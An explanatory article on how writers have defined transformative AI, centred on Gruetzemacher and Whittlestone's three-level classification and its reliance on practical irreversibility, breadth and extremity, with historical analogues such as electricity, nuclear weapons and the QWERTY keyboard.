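# Levels of transformative AI: narrowly transformative, transformative and radically transformative

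## What transformative AI means and why it was divided into levels

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that has, or could have, very large effects on society, regardless of how it works or how closely it resembles a human mind. Most other terms for advanced AI refer to its abilities. "Human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually mean a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can, and "superintelligence" means one that far surpasses people in nearly every field.

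Writers disagree about how large a change must be to count as "transformative". Some use the word for the reorganisation of a single industry, while others reserve it for changes as large as the industrial revolution. In response, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, 2022) divided transformative AI into three levels: narrowly transformative, transformative and radically transformative.

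### Effects instead of abilities

In an influential early definition, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) described transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In May 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, was planning to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, and Holden Karnofsky set out which kind of AI it had in mind. He judged the importance of a cause by how many people it affects and how deeply, and he wanted to know the largest effect AI could conceivably have. He used the two revolutions as the benchmark because they were the biggest changes he could find in history.

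Karnofsky had practical reasons for leaving human abilities out of his definition. An AI system might read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, yet be unable to do much else. It would not count as AGI, but a funder worried about large effects would still want to know about it, and its risks might differ from those of a superintelligence. The definition also mattered for forecasting. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and it was important to his view that there were many routes to it, some of which did not require copying most of what a human brain does. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that "human-level AI" and "AGI" are poorly defined terms that may not identify the systems that matter most to society.

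Defining a technology by its effects has a cost, though. An engineer can test whether a system writes working code, but nobody can test in advance whether it will change civilisation. Karnofsky tried to reduce the guesswork with a second, more detailed definition, which a system could meet in any of three ways:

- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of the required size.
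- It could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of its wages.
- It could be a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of the transition.

This definition again refers to what a system can do, most plainly in the clause about jobs. Karnofsky conceded that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. For example, a system might be able to do most jobs and still transform little if laws or habits kept employers from using it.

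### Four definitions that do not agree

By January 2019, three more definitions had appeared. Allan Dafoe (2018) gave one in *AI Governance*, a research agenda on how institutions should handle advanced AI. Michael Horowitz (2018) gave another in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, an article on military power. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe (2019) gave the third in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on American public opinion.

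| Source | What counts as transformative AI | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | AI that brings about a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution | Effect, on the largest historical scale |
| Dafoe | Advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power" | Possible effect, of intermediate size |
| Horowitz | AI that can go beyond a narrow task but "falls short of achieving superintelligence" | Ability |
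| Zhang and Dafoe | Advanced AI whose "long-term impacts may be as profound as the industrial revolution" | Possible effect in the long run, on the largest scale |

Unlike the others, Horowitz defines transformative AI without reference to its effects on society. He places it on a line between the Go-playing program AlphaGo and superintelligence, leaning towards the general end. He gives the definition only in passing, since his article is about narrow systems, and cites Dafoe's slides, *Governing the AI Revolution*, for it. Those slides include a list headed "Narrow Transformative Capabilities", with finance, surveillance and cyber operations among its entries. Horowitz's wording therefore excludes narrow abilities that Dafoe calls transformative.

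Dafoe knew that "transformative" had several uses and chose among them deliberately. His definition falls between what he calls, in a footnote, "revolutionary impacts", which are on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and the "mundane reorganization of industries". He thought a broader concept would let researchers join the wider conversation about AI, most of which is not about revolutions, but he admitted that it might also distract them from the most important effects. Five months later, his report with Zhang again used the industrial revolution as the benchmark.

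That later wording appears in a description of the authors' research centre at the back of the report. The survey of 2,000 American adults covered many topics, including automation at work and trust in the organisations that build AI. Its term for advanced future AI was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. The median respondent gave this a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. That figure is a forecast of machine abilities and not of transformative AI, which is defined by its effects.

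The definitions classify some systems differently. Suppose a government installs AI software that picks out faces and phrases from cameras and phones, cheaply enough to watch everybody, and organised opposition in that country becomes impossible. This software is transformative AI under Dafoe's definition, since he lists new tools of state repression among the ways AI could transform society. It is not transformative under Horowitz's, because each component does one narrow recognition task. Karnofsky discusses a similar case, a dramatic leap in surveillance, and says that the answer would depend on how events played out. One country's dictatorship would hardly rival the industrial revolution, but the same software used by most of the world's governments might. A superintelligence that remade the world economy would meet Karnofsky's and Dafoe's definitions but exceed Horowitz's upper limit.

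The term "transformative AI" is ambiguous because people use it to mean several things. Each meaning is also vague, because some borderline cases are unclear from its wording. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object to both problems. They ask what would make a change in welfare "radical" and what it would mean for a change to be "comparable" to the industrial revolution.

### What readers took the word to mean

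Companies and governments, meanwhile, used the word for things that were already happening. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give examples from 2018: a Deloitte report on how AI was transforming finance, a Brookings Institution report on how it was transforming the world, and a White House statement that it was "quickly transforming American life and American business". In this usage, automating a bank's loan decisions counts as transformation. Few people who use the word this way are comparing AI to the shift from hunting and gathering to farming.

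The looser usage caused confusion about the stricter one. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the organisation's definition misunderstood it, and understandably. He partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase associated with Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum. The phrase sounds like Karnofsky's definition but typically refers to a much smaller change.

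Muehlhauser's remedy was to chart six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. His longer study of the data lists them as life expectancy, income per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, the share living in a democracy, and a score for war-making capacity. These measures changed much more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. Open Philanthropy meant a change of that size by "transformative". Muehlhauser acknowledges that the chart has gaps. He found no usable long-run figures for how happy people felt or for their social lives, and the agricultural revolution mostly happened before records began.

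Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of being developed by 2036, but Muehlhauser explained that this did not mean the world would look transformed by then. He compared the situation to 1810, when the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been nearly guaranteed but most had yet to arrive.

The confusion continued after his note. In *Beyond the AI Hype*, a later report for EU policymakers, the Centre for Future Generations found that definitions still ranged from small reorganisations of industry to a new industrial revolution. Citing the lack of clarity, it adopted Dafoe's intermediate wording.

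### Historical yardsticks

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that earlier writers had made historical comparisons without using economic historians' findings on technological change. Their own paper draws on three ideas from those findings.

The smallest unit in the classification is the general purpose technology, which the economist Richard Lipsey and colleagues define as a technology that starts with much room for improvement and ends up in wide use, with many applications and many spillover effects on other activities. Electricity is the standard example, and steam engines, semiconductors and computers also qualify. The economic gains can be slow to appear because they often depend on a long series of complementary inventions. Nuclear weapons profoundly changed warfare and diplomacy, but they are not a general purpose technology because they have few other uses. A classification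 based only on general purpose technologies would therefore miss an important kind of transformation.

Technologies also arrive in clusters. The physicist and economist Robert Ayres counted five technological transformations since the late eighteenth century, each associated with one or more general purpose technologies:

| Period | Change |
|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | From water power to the large-scale use of coal |
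| 1825–1850 | Steam power in textiles and on the railways |
| 1860–1900 | Steel, mechanised manufacturing, electric light, telephones and motors |
| 1930–1950 | Synthetic materials and electronics |
| From about 1980 | The merging of computers and telecommunications |

Ayres treats the first two together as the first industrial revolution and the third as a possible second industrial revolution. By his count, a "transformation" happens every few decades, so the claim that AI will cause the next one is fairly modest.

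Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reserve the term "production revolutions" for the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which are at the top of the scale. The agricultural revolution turned hunter-gatherers into large settled societies, and the industrial revolution brought mechanised factories, fast population growth and rising living standards. In their view, neither electricity nor the internal combustion engine did anything comparable alone. They also count the long economic growth that followed coal and steam in Britain as part of the industrial revolution, which makes it a very demanding standard.

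This growth leads some historians to see a break in kind. Earlier societies also had flourishing periods, but these faded. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote, calls the industrial revolution a "phase transition" after which "the old parameters no longer hold". Mokyr shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on why growth has lasted for two centuries after stagnation had been common. According to Nobel Prize Outreach's summary, *Joel Mokyr* (2025), he argues that inventions can keep generating further inventions only once people can explain scientifically why they work, and only in a society open to new ideas. John Komlos, in *The Industrial Revolution as the Escape from the Malthusian Trap*, describes the break in terms of population. Industrial societies escaped the Malthusian trap, in which extra output feeds extra people until living standards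 fall back to where they were.

The break is much easier to see in hindsight. Steam power added little to British growth before about 1830, and some historians have rejected the idea of an industrial revolution altogether. Dafoe makes a related point in defending his intermediate definition, which is that the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people at the time.

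### The three levels

Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University, and Whittlestone, of the University of Cambridge, based their levels on historical cases. Narrowly transformative AI could change one domain, such as warfare or education, in a practically irreversible way, meaning that even a motivated group could not undo the change. Nuclear weapons changed warfare in this way. Transformative AI, the middle level, could bring practically irreversible change to most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI could bring change that is equally broad and as extreme as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

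The middle level is called simply "transformative AI", which is awkward because the same term also covers all three levels. "The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence" aims to encourage discussion of this level in particular. It argues that debate about AI tended to concern either its immediate effects or the arrival of human-level machines, and that many people thought radical transformation was centuries away or impossible. A wider group of scholars might take the middle level seriously, since it involves an effect about as large as electricity's.

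Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put the disputed case of AI surveillance on the lowest level because its widespread use could irreversibly change policing, privacy and the power of the state, even without further technical advances. They acknowledge that one could argue for a higher level if surveillance led to authoritarian rule that nobody could remove.

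## Practically irreversible change as the condition every level shares

AI surveillance qualifies as narrowly transformative because the change it brings is practically irreversible, and the other two levels also require irreversibility. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat practically irreversible change as the core of what "transformative" means, and they use breadth and extremity only to sort the changes that meet this condition. A change that people could undo isn't transformative at any level, however large it is.

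### Verbruggen's three marks

The idea comes from ecological economics. Following Aviel Verbruggen, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change irreversible if its effects last a long time, undoing it is impossible or extremely costly, and it creates, destroys or impairs something with no functional equivalent.

Verbruggen's own account, in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (2013), treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Verbruggen criticized writers on decision-making for defining reversibility poorly, and proposed "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". Reversibility in this sense runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility at the far end. The three marks are therefore variables: how long the effects last, how much it would cost to revoke them, and how well something else could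 replace what has been lost.

The last variable depends partly on what people value. Suppose a developer cuts down an old wood and plants a new one of the same size nearby. Someone who wants timber and flood protection will eventually have a substitute, but someone who loved that particular wood has lost it for good. In Verbruggen's terms, substitutability depends on how much weight people give to a thing's strict identity relative to its function.

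Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone turn the sliding scale into a yes-or-no condition. They say "practically" because it is very hard to be sure that a change is irreversible in theory. A change counts if no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources it has by the time the change has happened. Even a rich and determined government would have to be unable to reverse it, so a change doesn't qualify just because nobody wants to go back or because ordinary consumers couldn't manage it.

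### Electricity and nuclear weapons

Electricity easily has the first mark, since its effects have lasted for well over a century. The second is less simple because engineers could physically switch off the world's power grids, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that this would very likely cause a catastrophic loss of life by disrupting healthcare and international trade. Some uses of electricity have functional equivalents, such as gaslight for bulbs and steam engines for motors, but nothing without electricity does the work of a telephone network or a computer.

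Electricity meets the condition of practically irreversible change only because the condition includes Verbruggen's clause about the extreme cost of reversal. It would not qualify if reversal had to be strictly impossible, because a state with enough nuclear weapons could wreck most of the world's grids.

Nuclear weapons meet the condition for a different reason. Daily life doesn't depend on them, so governments could dismantle every warhead without disrupting it, but they would still know how to build more. Each great power would then have to plan for a rival that rearmed in secret. A good treaty could make rearming slow and expensive, but it could not restore the situation that existed before nuclear weapons. What states have to fear from each other has changed irreversibly, even though the number of weapons has fallen a long way since the 1980s.

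Applying the test of practical irreversibility correctly depends on first describing the change correctly. "The world has nuclear weapons" and "war between great powers now carries the risk of nuclear attack" sound like the same change, but governments could reverse only the first.

### How a choice becomes locked in

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone connect irreversibility with lock-in, which happens when so many people use a technology for some purpose that changing course becomes extremely difficult. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), introduced the problem with an imaginary island. Cars arrive there all at once, and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. At first drivers choose more or less at random. As soon as one side gets ahead by chance, it becomes the safer choice, and eventually everyone drives on it. Nobody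 could have predicted which side would win, and it need not be the better one.

Arthur then built a simple model. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive in random order and choose once. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Let *p* be the extra value that an A-lover places on A, and let *r* be the value that each earlier buyer adds to a technology. An A-lover will choose B when

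*r* × (B's lead over A) > *p*

If *p* is 10 and *r* is 1, this happens once B is more than 10 buyers ahead. The B-lovers were already choosing B, so from then on every new buyer chooses B and its lead can only grow. Likewise, every new buyer chooses A if A gets far enough ahead, so a short run of luck near the beginning can settle the market permanently.

In the model, lock-in also gets harder to undo as B's lead grows. When B leads by 11 buyers, an A-lover prefers B by 1 unit, so a subsidy slightly larger than 1 would win the A-lover back. When B leads by 1,000, the subsidy has to exceed 990. This fits the later conclusion of Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily move an economy off a path it has locked into.

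Lock-in of this kind is weaker than practical irreversibility, though. It means that individual choices and modest incentives won't change the outcome, but governments have stronger tools. A motivated group can reverse Arthur's introductory example, the side of the road people drive on. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right overnight in September 1967.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) traced the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who spent six years rearranging the keys of his typewriter so that its metal arms would jam less often. Mechanics at Remington finished the arrangement in 1873. QWERTY machines were still rare at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had little more than 5,000 of them by David's estimate. Rival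 designs soon eliminated jamming, and some used an "Ideal" keyboard whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David's explanation begins with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most machines had, so each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY a better choice for the next one. Because changing a machine's keys was cheaper than retraining a typist, manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

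QWERTY clearly has the first of Verbruggen's marks, having lasted for about 150 years. David's evidence on the cost of revoking it is mixed. He describes US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which retraining typists on a rival layout, the Dvorak keyboard, paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. He also mentions that the Apple IIc computer had a built-in switch for converting to Dvorak. If the Navy's figures were right, a large organisation could have abandoned QWERTY at any time, and the difficulty was getting everyone else to switch at the same time. QWERTY does worst on the third mark, the lack of a functional equivalent, because Dvorak does the same job.

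QWERTY therefore narrowly fails on a strict reading, but passes on a looser one in which lock-in is enough. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use it as an example of lock-in and say only that it is "very unlikely to change", which is a weaker claim than saying that no motivated group could change it.

QWERTY is also problematic as evidence because people disagree about whether it was a mistake. David thought the industry had standardised on "the wrong system", but *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) found that the layout was close to the best solution its designers could have managed in 1873 to a serious but temporary problem. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a magazine article critical of the whole idea, accepts that the past influences the future but describes this as little more than the observation that some things are durable. The claim that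 people are trapped in choices that no longer suit them is much stronger.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone avoid this quarrel by using "lock-in" without judging whether the path was good. That is sensible, since electricity is locked in and few people regret it. But the quarrel still affects their test. If Dvorak is only slightly better, QWERTY may have lasted because nobody badly wants to replace it, and in that case its long survival is weak evidence about whether a motivated group could.

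Irreversibility alone does not make a change important. If governments made the QWERTY keyboard layout permanent tomorrow, hardly anyone's life would be different. This matters most for narrowly transformative AI, because its definition sets no minimum size for the change. For example, hospitals might adopt an AI system for writing medical notes and become so dependent on its clumsy format that nobody could ever replace it. Read literally, the definition would cover this system, because it would have caused a practically irreversible change in one sector. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone evidently don't want that result, since elsewhere in their paper they write of irreversible change to "important domains", but their definition of the lowest level omits the word "important".

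### Irreversible change to a whole society

Other writers apply irreversibility only to changes on the largest scale. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies scenarios for advanced AI, defines transformative AI as AI that causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". A keyboard or note-taking system could not meet that definition. The definition is as broad as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level, and it uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions as loose benchmarks.

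Convergence Analysis's definition differs from Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's in two ways that greatly change its meaning. It leaves out "practically", but hardly any social change is literally irreversible if people have unlimited time and resources to undo it. It also says "causes" instead of "with the potential to lead to", so strictly nobody could call a system transformative until it had already transformed society. The organisation suggests that AI automating a large fraction of current tasks would be a sign that such a transformation could happen. That would be a huge change, but people might still be able to take the tasks back.

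Most definitions of transformative AI don't mention reversibility. Matthijs Maas collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*. Six of them define "transformative AI", and only two of those mention reversibility. One is Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's. The other covers advances that could affect society in "significant and hard-to-reverse ways". "Hard-to-reverse" is closer to Verbruggen's sliding scale than "irreversible" is, and it doesn't require proof that reversal is impossible, but it doesn't specify how hard reversal must be.

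Karnofsky's definition is one of the four that leave out reversibility, since it relies entirely on size. His benchmarks, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, were in practice irreversible, and arguably a change would have to last to be comparable to them, but Karnofsky didn't make that a condition. Suppose AI raised living standards as much as the industrial revolution did, and the gains disappeared after fifty years because governments shut the systems down. Under Karnofsky's definition, people could reasonably disagree about whether this had been a comparable transition. Under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's, the change would not qualify, however much it had benefited people, because governments had been able to reverse it.

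### Large changes that people can undo

The lockdowns of 2020 were broad and extreme but reversible. That spring, governments closed schools, offices and borders across most of the world, and within weeks billions of people changed how they worked, learned and travelled. Governments lifted nearly all of these rules within a few years, though some effects remained, such as more working from home.

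AI could cause a large but temporary change. Companies might hand most office work to AI systems, unemployment might soar, and five years later voters might force the companies to rehire people. AI would dominate politics for those five years, but the change would not be transformative on any of the three levels because it was reversed.

Irreversible change deserves special attention because if it turns out badly, people can't correct their mistake. That is a reason to worry more about irreversible changes, but it doesn't show that the word "transformative" should apply only to them.

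A defender of the condition might reply that the levels require only the *potential* for irreversible change. Before the voters acted, nobody could have been sure that they would succeed, so the office systems had that potential and met the condition. But almost any powerful technology might become impossible to remove if events went badly enough, so the condition would exclude little if read this way.

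Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also apply the condition to "trajectories of human life and progress" rather than to single events. The distinction matters for catastrophes such as the Black Death, where the deaths were irreversible but Europe's population eventually recovered. In Verbruggen's terms, the Black Death was an irreversible catastrophe if judged by the strict identity of what was lost, but a very long interruption if judged by the size of the population.

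### When a change becomes irreversible

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone explain in a footnote that the test applies only to changes that have already happened, not to those still under way or merely anticipated. QWERTY shows why they need this rule. In 1880, when about 5,000 typewriters were in use, a handful of manufacturers could have agreed on another layout. By the mid-1890s, on David's account, it was too late to switch, but nothing had marked the point at which that became true.

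Anyone who calls a present-day AI system transformative is therefore predicting both that it will cause a change and that the change will be practically irreversible. Maas raises a related worry that people may be able to apply any definition based on social impact only in retrospect, after AI systems have spread through the economy, which makes such definitions less suitable for regulation. Regulators would most like to know whether a change will be irreversible while they can still prevent it.

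Whether a change is practically irreversible also depends on how long people have to reverse it. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 scientific papers that made substantial use of these terms and found that only about a quarter defined them. Some authors used "irreversible" for changes that could never be reversed, such as the extinction of a species, while others used it for changes that could not be reversed within a given period. Two influential climate papers distinguished a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

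Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone don't specify a period within which a change would have to be reversed, and for social change the length of that period matters a great deal. A government with five years to get rid of QWERTY would have to retrain millions of adults, but with fifty years it could teach children another layout and wait for them to replace the adults who type on QWERTY.

### Reversing what seemed irreversible

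A system can qualify as radically transformative AI, the top level, either by radically changing the measures of human progress or by reversing social trends "previously thought of as practically irreversible". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of colonialism, whose effects, they say, have arguably been locked in to some degree for many nations. They say radically transformative AI might easily reverse the resulting inequalities, or might strengthen them.

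Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone can consistently call a change irreversible even if a later technology reverses it, because their test refers to what groups could do at a particular time. Past governments and liberation movements lacked the means to undo colonialism's economic effects, and a future group with better technology would not alter that fact. But this makes irreversibility relative to the tools available. Nuclear weapons changed warfare irreversibly given today's technology, but a perfect missile defence might one day reverse this change.

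Requiring practically irreversible change is especially awkward in a classification of AI, because the more powerful people expect future AI to be, the fewer of today's changes they can regard as permanent. Someone who believes that radically transformative AI is twenty years away should perhaps doubt that AI surveillance installed this year will be irreversible. That doubt is justified only if the people who want to undo the surveillance can use the new technology, and a government that relies on surveillance will have a strong reason to stop them.

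The clause is also loosely worded, because it covers any trend that enough people *thought* was irreversible. AI could therefore meet this part of the definition by reversing a trend that was never very firmly fixed.

### The exclusion of racial and gender bias

Image-recognition and language systems can reproduce racial and gender biases, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave this problem off their scale because they think it cannot lead to practically irreversible change. They acknowledge the problem in a footnote, but write that humanity has made much progress on such biases over the past century, so these issues are "reversible to some significant degree".

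This reasoning is weak, because a century of partial progress is compatible with the problem being very hard to reverse. Many highly motivated groups have spent that century trying to end racial and gender discrimination, yet discrimination persists. On Verbruggen's sliding scale, this would suggest something well short of full reversibility. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's yes-or-no test needs a cut-off on that scale, and they don't explain why bias should fall on the reversible side while QWERTY serves as an example of lock-in.

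The exclusion also fits badly with what they say about colonialism. In the same paper, they allow that colonialism's effects may have been locked in for a long time, and racial inequality is one of those effects in many countries. It is hard to see how the inequality between nations could be locked in while the prejudice that accompanied it remained reversible.

Their footnote also doesn't distinguish between stopping a technology and undoing its effects. *Reversible experiments*, a paper on the underground disposal of nuclear waste, counts a technology as reversible only if people can both stop its further development and use and undo its undesirable consequences. Engineers may be able to retrain a biased face-recognition system, or the police may stop using it, but neither step gives back the years that someone spent in prison after a false match. And since the levels concern potential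 effects, past progress against human prejudice doesn't rule out a future in which governments build biased systems so deeply into policing, credit and welfare that removing them becomes extremely costly. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept this kind of argument about surveillance.

A better reason for leaving bias off the scale would have been that most biased AI systems so far have continued or worsened existing inequalities, without clearly putting any part of society on a new course. This reason does not depend on whether bias can be reversed. It would hold only as long as the facts supported it, so a biased system that did change the course of, say, criminal justice could still qualify.

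The choice of reason has practical consequences. Buhr and her colleagues note that research on whether environmental damage is reversible may affect how willing societies are to pay to prevent it. If the same is true of AI, calling bias reversible could make it seem less urgent. Yet irreversibility is a poor guide to importance, since the standard keyboard layout is practically irreversible and matters little.

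## How breadth and extremity separate the three levels

The keyboard layout and the electricity supply are both very hard to give up, but only electricity changed how almost everyone lives. To capture this difference, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compare irreversible changes by their breadth (how many aspects of life and society they affect) and extremity (how large they are relative to their period).

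Their final definitions, published in 2022, cover any AI technology or application with the potential to cause these changes:

| Level | Change | Indicator | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change "focused primarily in a specific domain or sector of society" | None given | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
| Transformative AI (the middle level) | Practically irreversible change "broad enough to impact most important aspects of life and society" | A pervasive rise in economic productivity | Electricity and the internal combustion engine |
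| Radically transformative AI | Everything the middle level requires, plus radical change in the measures of human progress and well-being, or the reversal of trends that had seemed irreversible | The measures themselves, such as economic output and health | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Narrowly transformative AI has no indicator, so people have to judge directly whether warfare or education has changed permanently. Transformative AI has to change most of life, but the change needn't be more extreme than at the narrow level. Electric light changed people's evenings less than nuclear weapons changed war between great powers, but electricity ranks higher because it also changed factories, hospitals, kitchens and the news. Radically transformative AI requires more extreme change than transformative AI, but not broader change.

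The same change can be extreme in one period and ordinary in another. A doubling of average income within a lifetime would have been extraordinary in 1700, but it has happened in many countries since 1950. AI that only kept incomes doubling at that pace would be important but not extreme for its time.

### How the definitions fit together

Radically transformative AI is a subset of transformative AI, since it has to meet all of the criteria for transformative AI. AI can't be both narrowly transformative and transformative, however, because narrowly transformative change has to stay mainly in one domain. Electricity irreversibly changed warfare, but it isn't an example of narrow transformation, because it changed nearly everything else as well.

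Anyone who gives radically transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 must give transformative AI at least a 30% chance of arriving by then. But a forecaster who expected AI's effects to spread everywhere at once could, without contradiction, give narrowly transformative AI a lower chance than transformative AI.

The line between "narrowly transformative" and "transformative" is clearer for changes than for AI systems. A change either stays mainly in one domain or it doesn't, but a single system might have the potential to cause both kinds of change. For example, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone classify autonomous weapons as narrowly transformative, but concede that these weapons could have much wider effects if they led to an unprecedented war between great powers.

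Some technologies also fall between the narrowly transformative and transformative levels. Satellite navigation changed shipping, farming and missile guidance, which is too many domains for the lower level and too few for the higher one. Nuclear technology falls into the same gap. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone write that its effects stayed within "a few domains", and they mention infrastructure as well as the military. They place it at the lower level by choosing a narrower analogue, the effect of nuclear *weapons* on *warfare*.

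The wording of the middle level is also ambiguous, because "most important aspects of life" could mean the majority of the important aspects or only the few that matter most. On the second reading, a technology that changed only food and medicine might qualify. The first reading fits the grammar better, and it also fits the paper's conclusion, which describes the middle level as change "across all of society".

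A pervasive rise in productivity is supposed to show that a change has reached the middle level, but general purpose technologies are often slow to raise productivity. According to an article published by the IMF (2025), AI may rival steam, electricity and computing but will probably also take time to have its full economic effect. Flat productivity figures are therefore weak evidence that AI falls short of the middle level. Productivity is also an incomplete indicator. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call it an oversimplification to expect only a "productivity bonus" from AI, because its effects on politics, power and daily life may matter at least as much.

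The middle level requires an irreversible change in most of life. Its analogues are general purpose technologies, but a technology can be general purpose without causing such a change. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), AI already qualifies as a general purpose technology, which makes it plausible that AI could reach the middle level.

Some economists doubt that AI is a general purpose technology. Prytkova and Vannuccini (2021) called the label premature and thought it would probably prove wrong. They agreed that AI improves quickly and complements other innovations, but they compared it to a large technical system in the making rather than a stand-alone technology. Power grids and railway networks are the classic examples of such systems. If this is right, asking which level a single AI application belongs to may make as little sense as asking how much one power station transformed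 society.

### Narrow but extreme change

Two dimensions, each with a low and a high setting, give four combinations. The classification has names for three of them:

| | Moderate for its period | Extreme for its period |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainly one domain** | Narrowly transformative AI | No name |
| **Most of life** | Transformative AI (the middle level) | Radically transformative AI |

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone discuss the problem only in a footnote. They write that breadth and extremity often go together, though there may be exceptions, and that they focused "for pragmatic reasons" on examples where the two vary together.

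Nuclear weapons don't fit this explanation. Earlier in the paper, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone justify the narrow category by arguing that a technology, such as nuclear weapons, can have "an extreme impact on a narrow yet important part" of life. So the lowest level's only historical analogue seems to belong in the unnamed cell.

Nuclear weapons are hard to place on this scale. They created a risk to the whole of civilisation, but ordinary life went on under deterrence and treaties (Makrehchi, 2025, *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*). Their effects have looked narrow on most days since 1945, but a full-scale nuclear war would have about the broadest effects possible and would radically change output, health and population. Because the levels are about potential, a literal reader could put nuclear weapons at the top of the scale.

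Makrehchi compares AI to nuclear technology, the industrial revolution and the history of computing, and thinks that all three comparisons apply at once. In his view, AI has the dangers of nuclear technology, reorganises work as industrialisation did and continues the trend that began with personal computers. This approach avoids picking one analogue, but it can't be used to judge whether one AI system is more transformative than another.

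Because the lowest level has no minimum size, hospitals stuck with a clumsy note-taking system could receive the same grade as armies that can't get rid of autonomous weapons. An obvious repair would be to split the level in two, but it would then be unclear how to order the levels. An enormous change to warfare is more extreme than a moderate change to everything, but it is also narrower, so breadth and extremity rank the two cases differently. A single ranking works only if breadth and extremity rise together, so the classification depends on the assumption in the footnote more than its position suggests.

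Neither breadth nor extremity measures speed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expect that AI could match electricity's effects in much less time, because it builds on information technology already in place. They worry that entrepreneurs would then struggle to find new uses for workers as quickly as AI displaced them. An electricity-sized change spread over ten years would have the same breadth as one spread over sixty, but would be much harder to live through. Makrehchi's rough test for this is whether labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months.

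### The evidence for the top line

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot world GDP and war-making capacity from 2000 BCE to the late twentieth century to show how the industrial revolution differed from other changes. The GDP figures are estimates by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and war-making capacity is a score devised by the historian Ian Morris. Both lines turn sharply upwards around the industrial revolution, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone conclude that changes of this size are unique in human history.

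Both measures are on logarithmic scales, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount. On an ordinary scale, steady growth can look like a sudden surge. If an economy grows by 1% a year for a thousand years, it ends up about 21,000 times larger, and almost two thirds of the total rise happens in the last century, even though the growth rate never changed. On a logarithmic scale, this growth is a straight line, and only a change in the growth rate can bend it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone remark in a footnote that ordinary scales show an even more dramatic effect, which is true but is a reason to distrust those scales.

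A bend on a logarithmic scale doesn't prove a sudden break. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?*, reports that commentators who checked the numbers found more evidence for a change in kind than for ordinary exponential growth. If it was a change of degree, history must have followed something like a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself keeps growing. Suppose growth is 0.1% a year in one century, 0.2% in the next and then 0.4%. The line bends upwards and eventually becomes very steep, even though the growth rate has doubled every century throughout. Freitas-Groff also worries that the early figures, for material goods as well as for war, may not be accurate enough to tell these possibilities apart.

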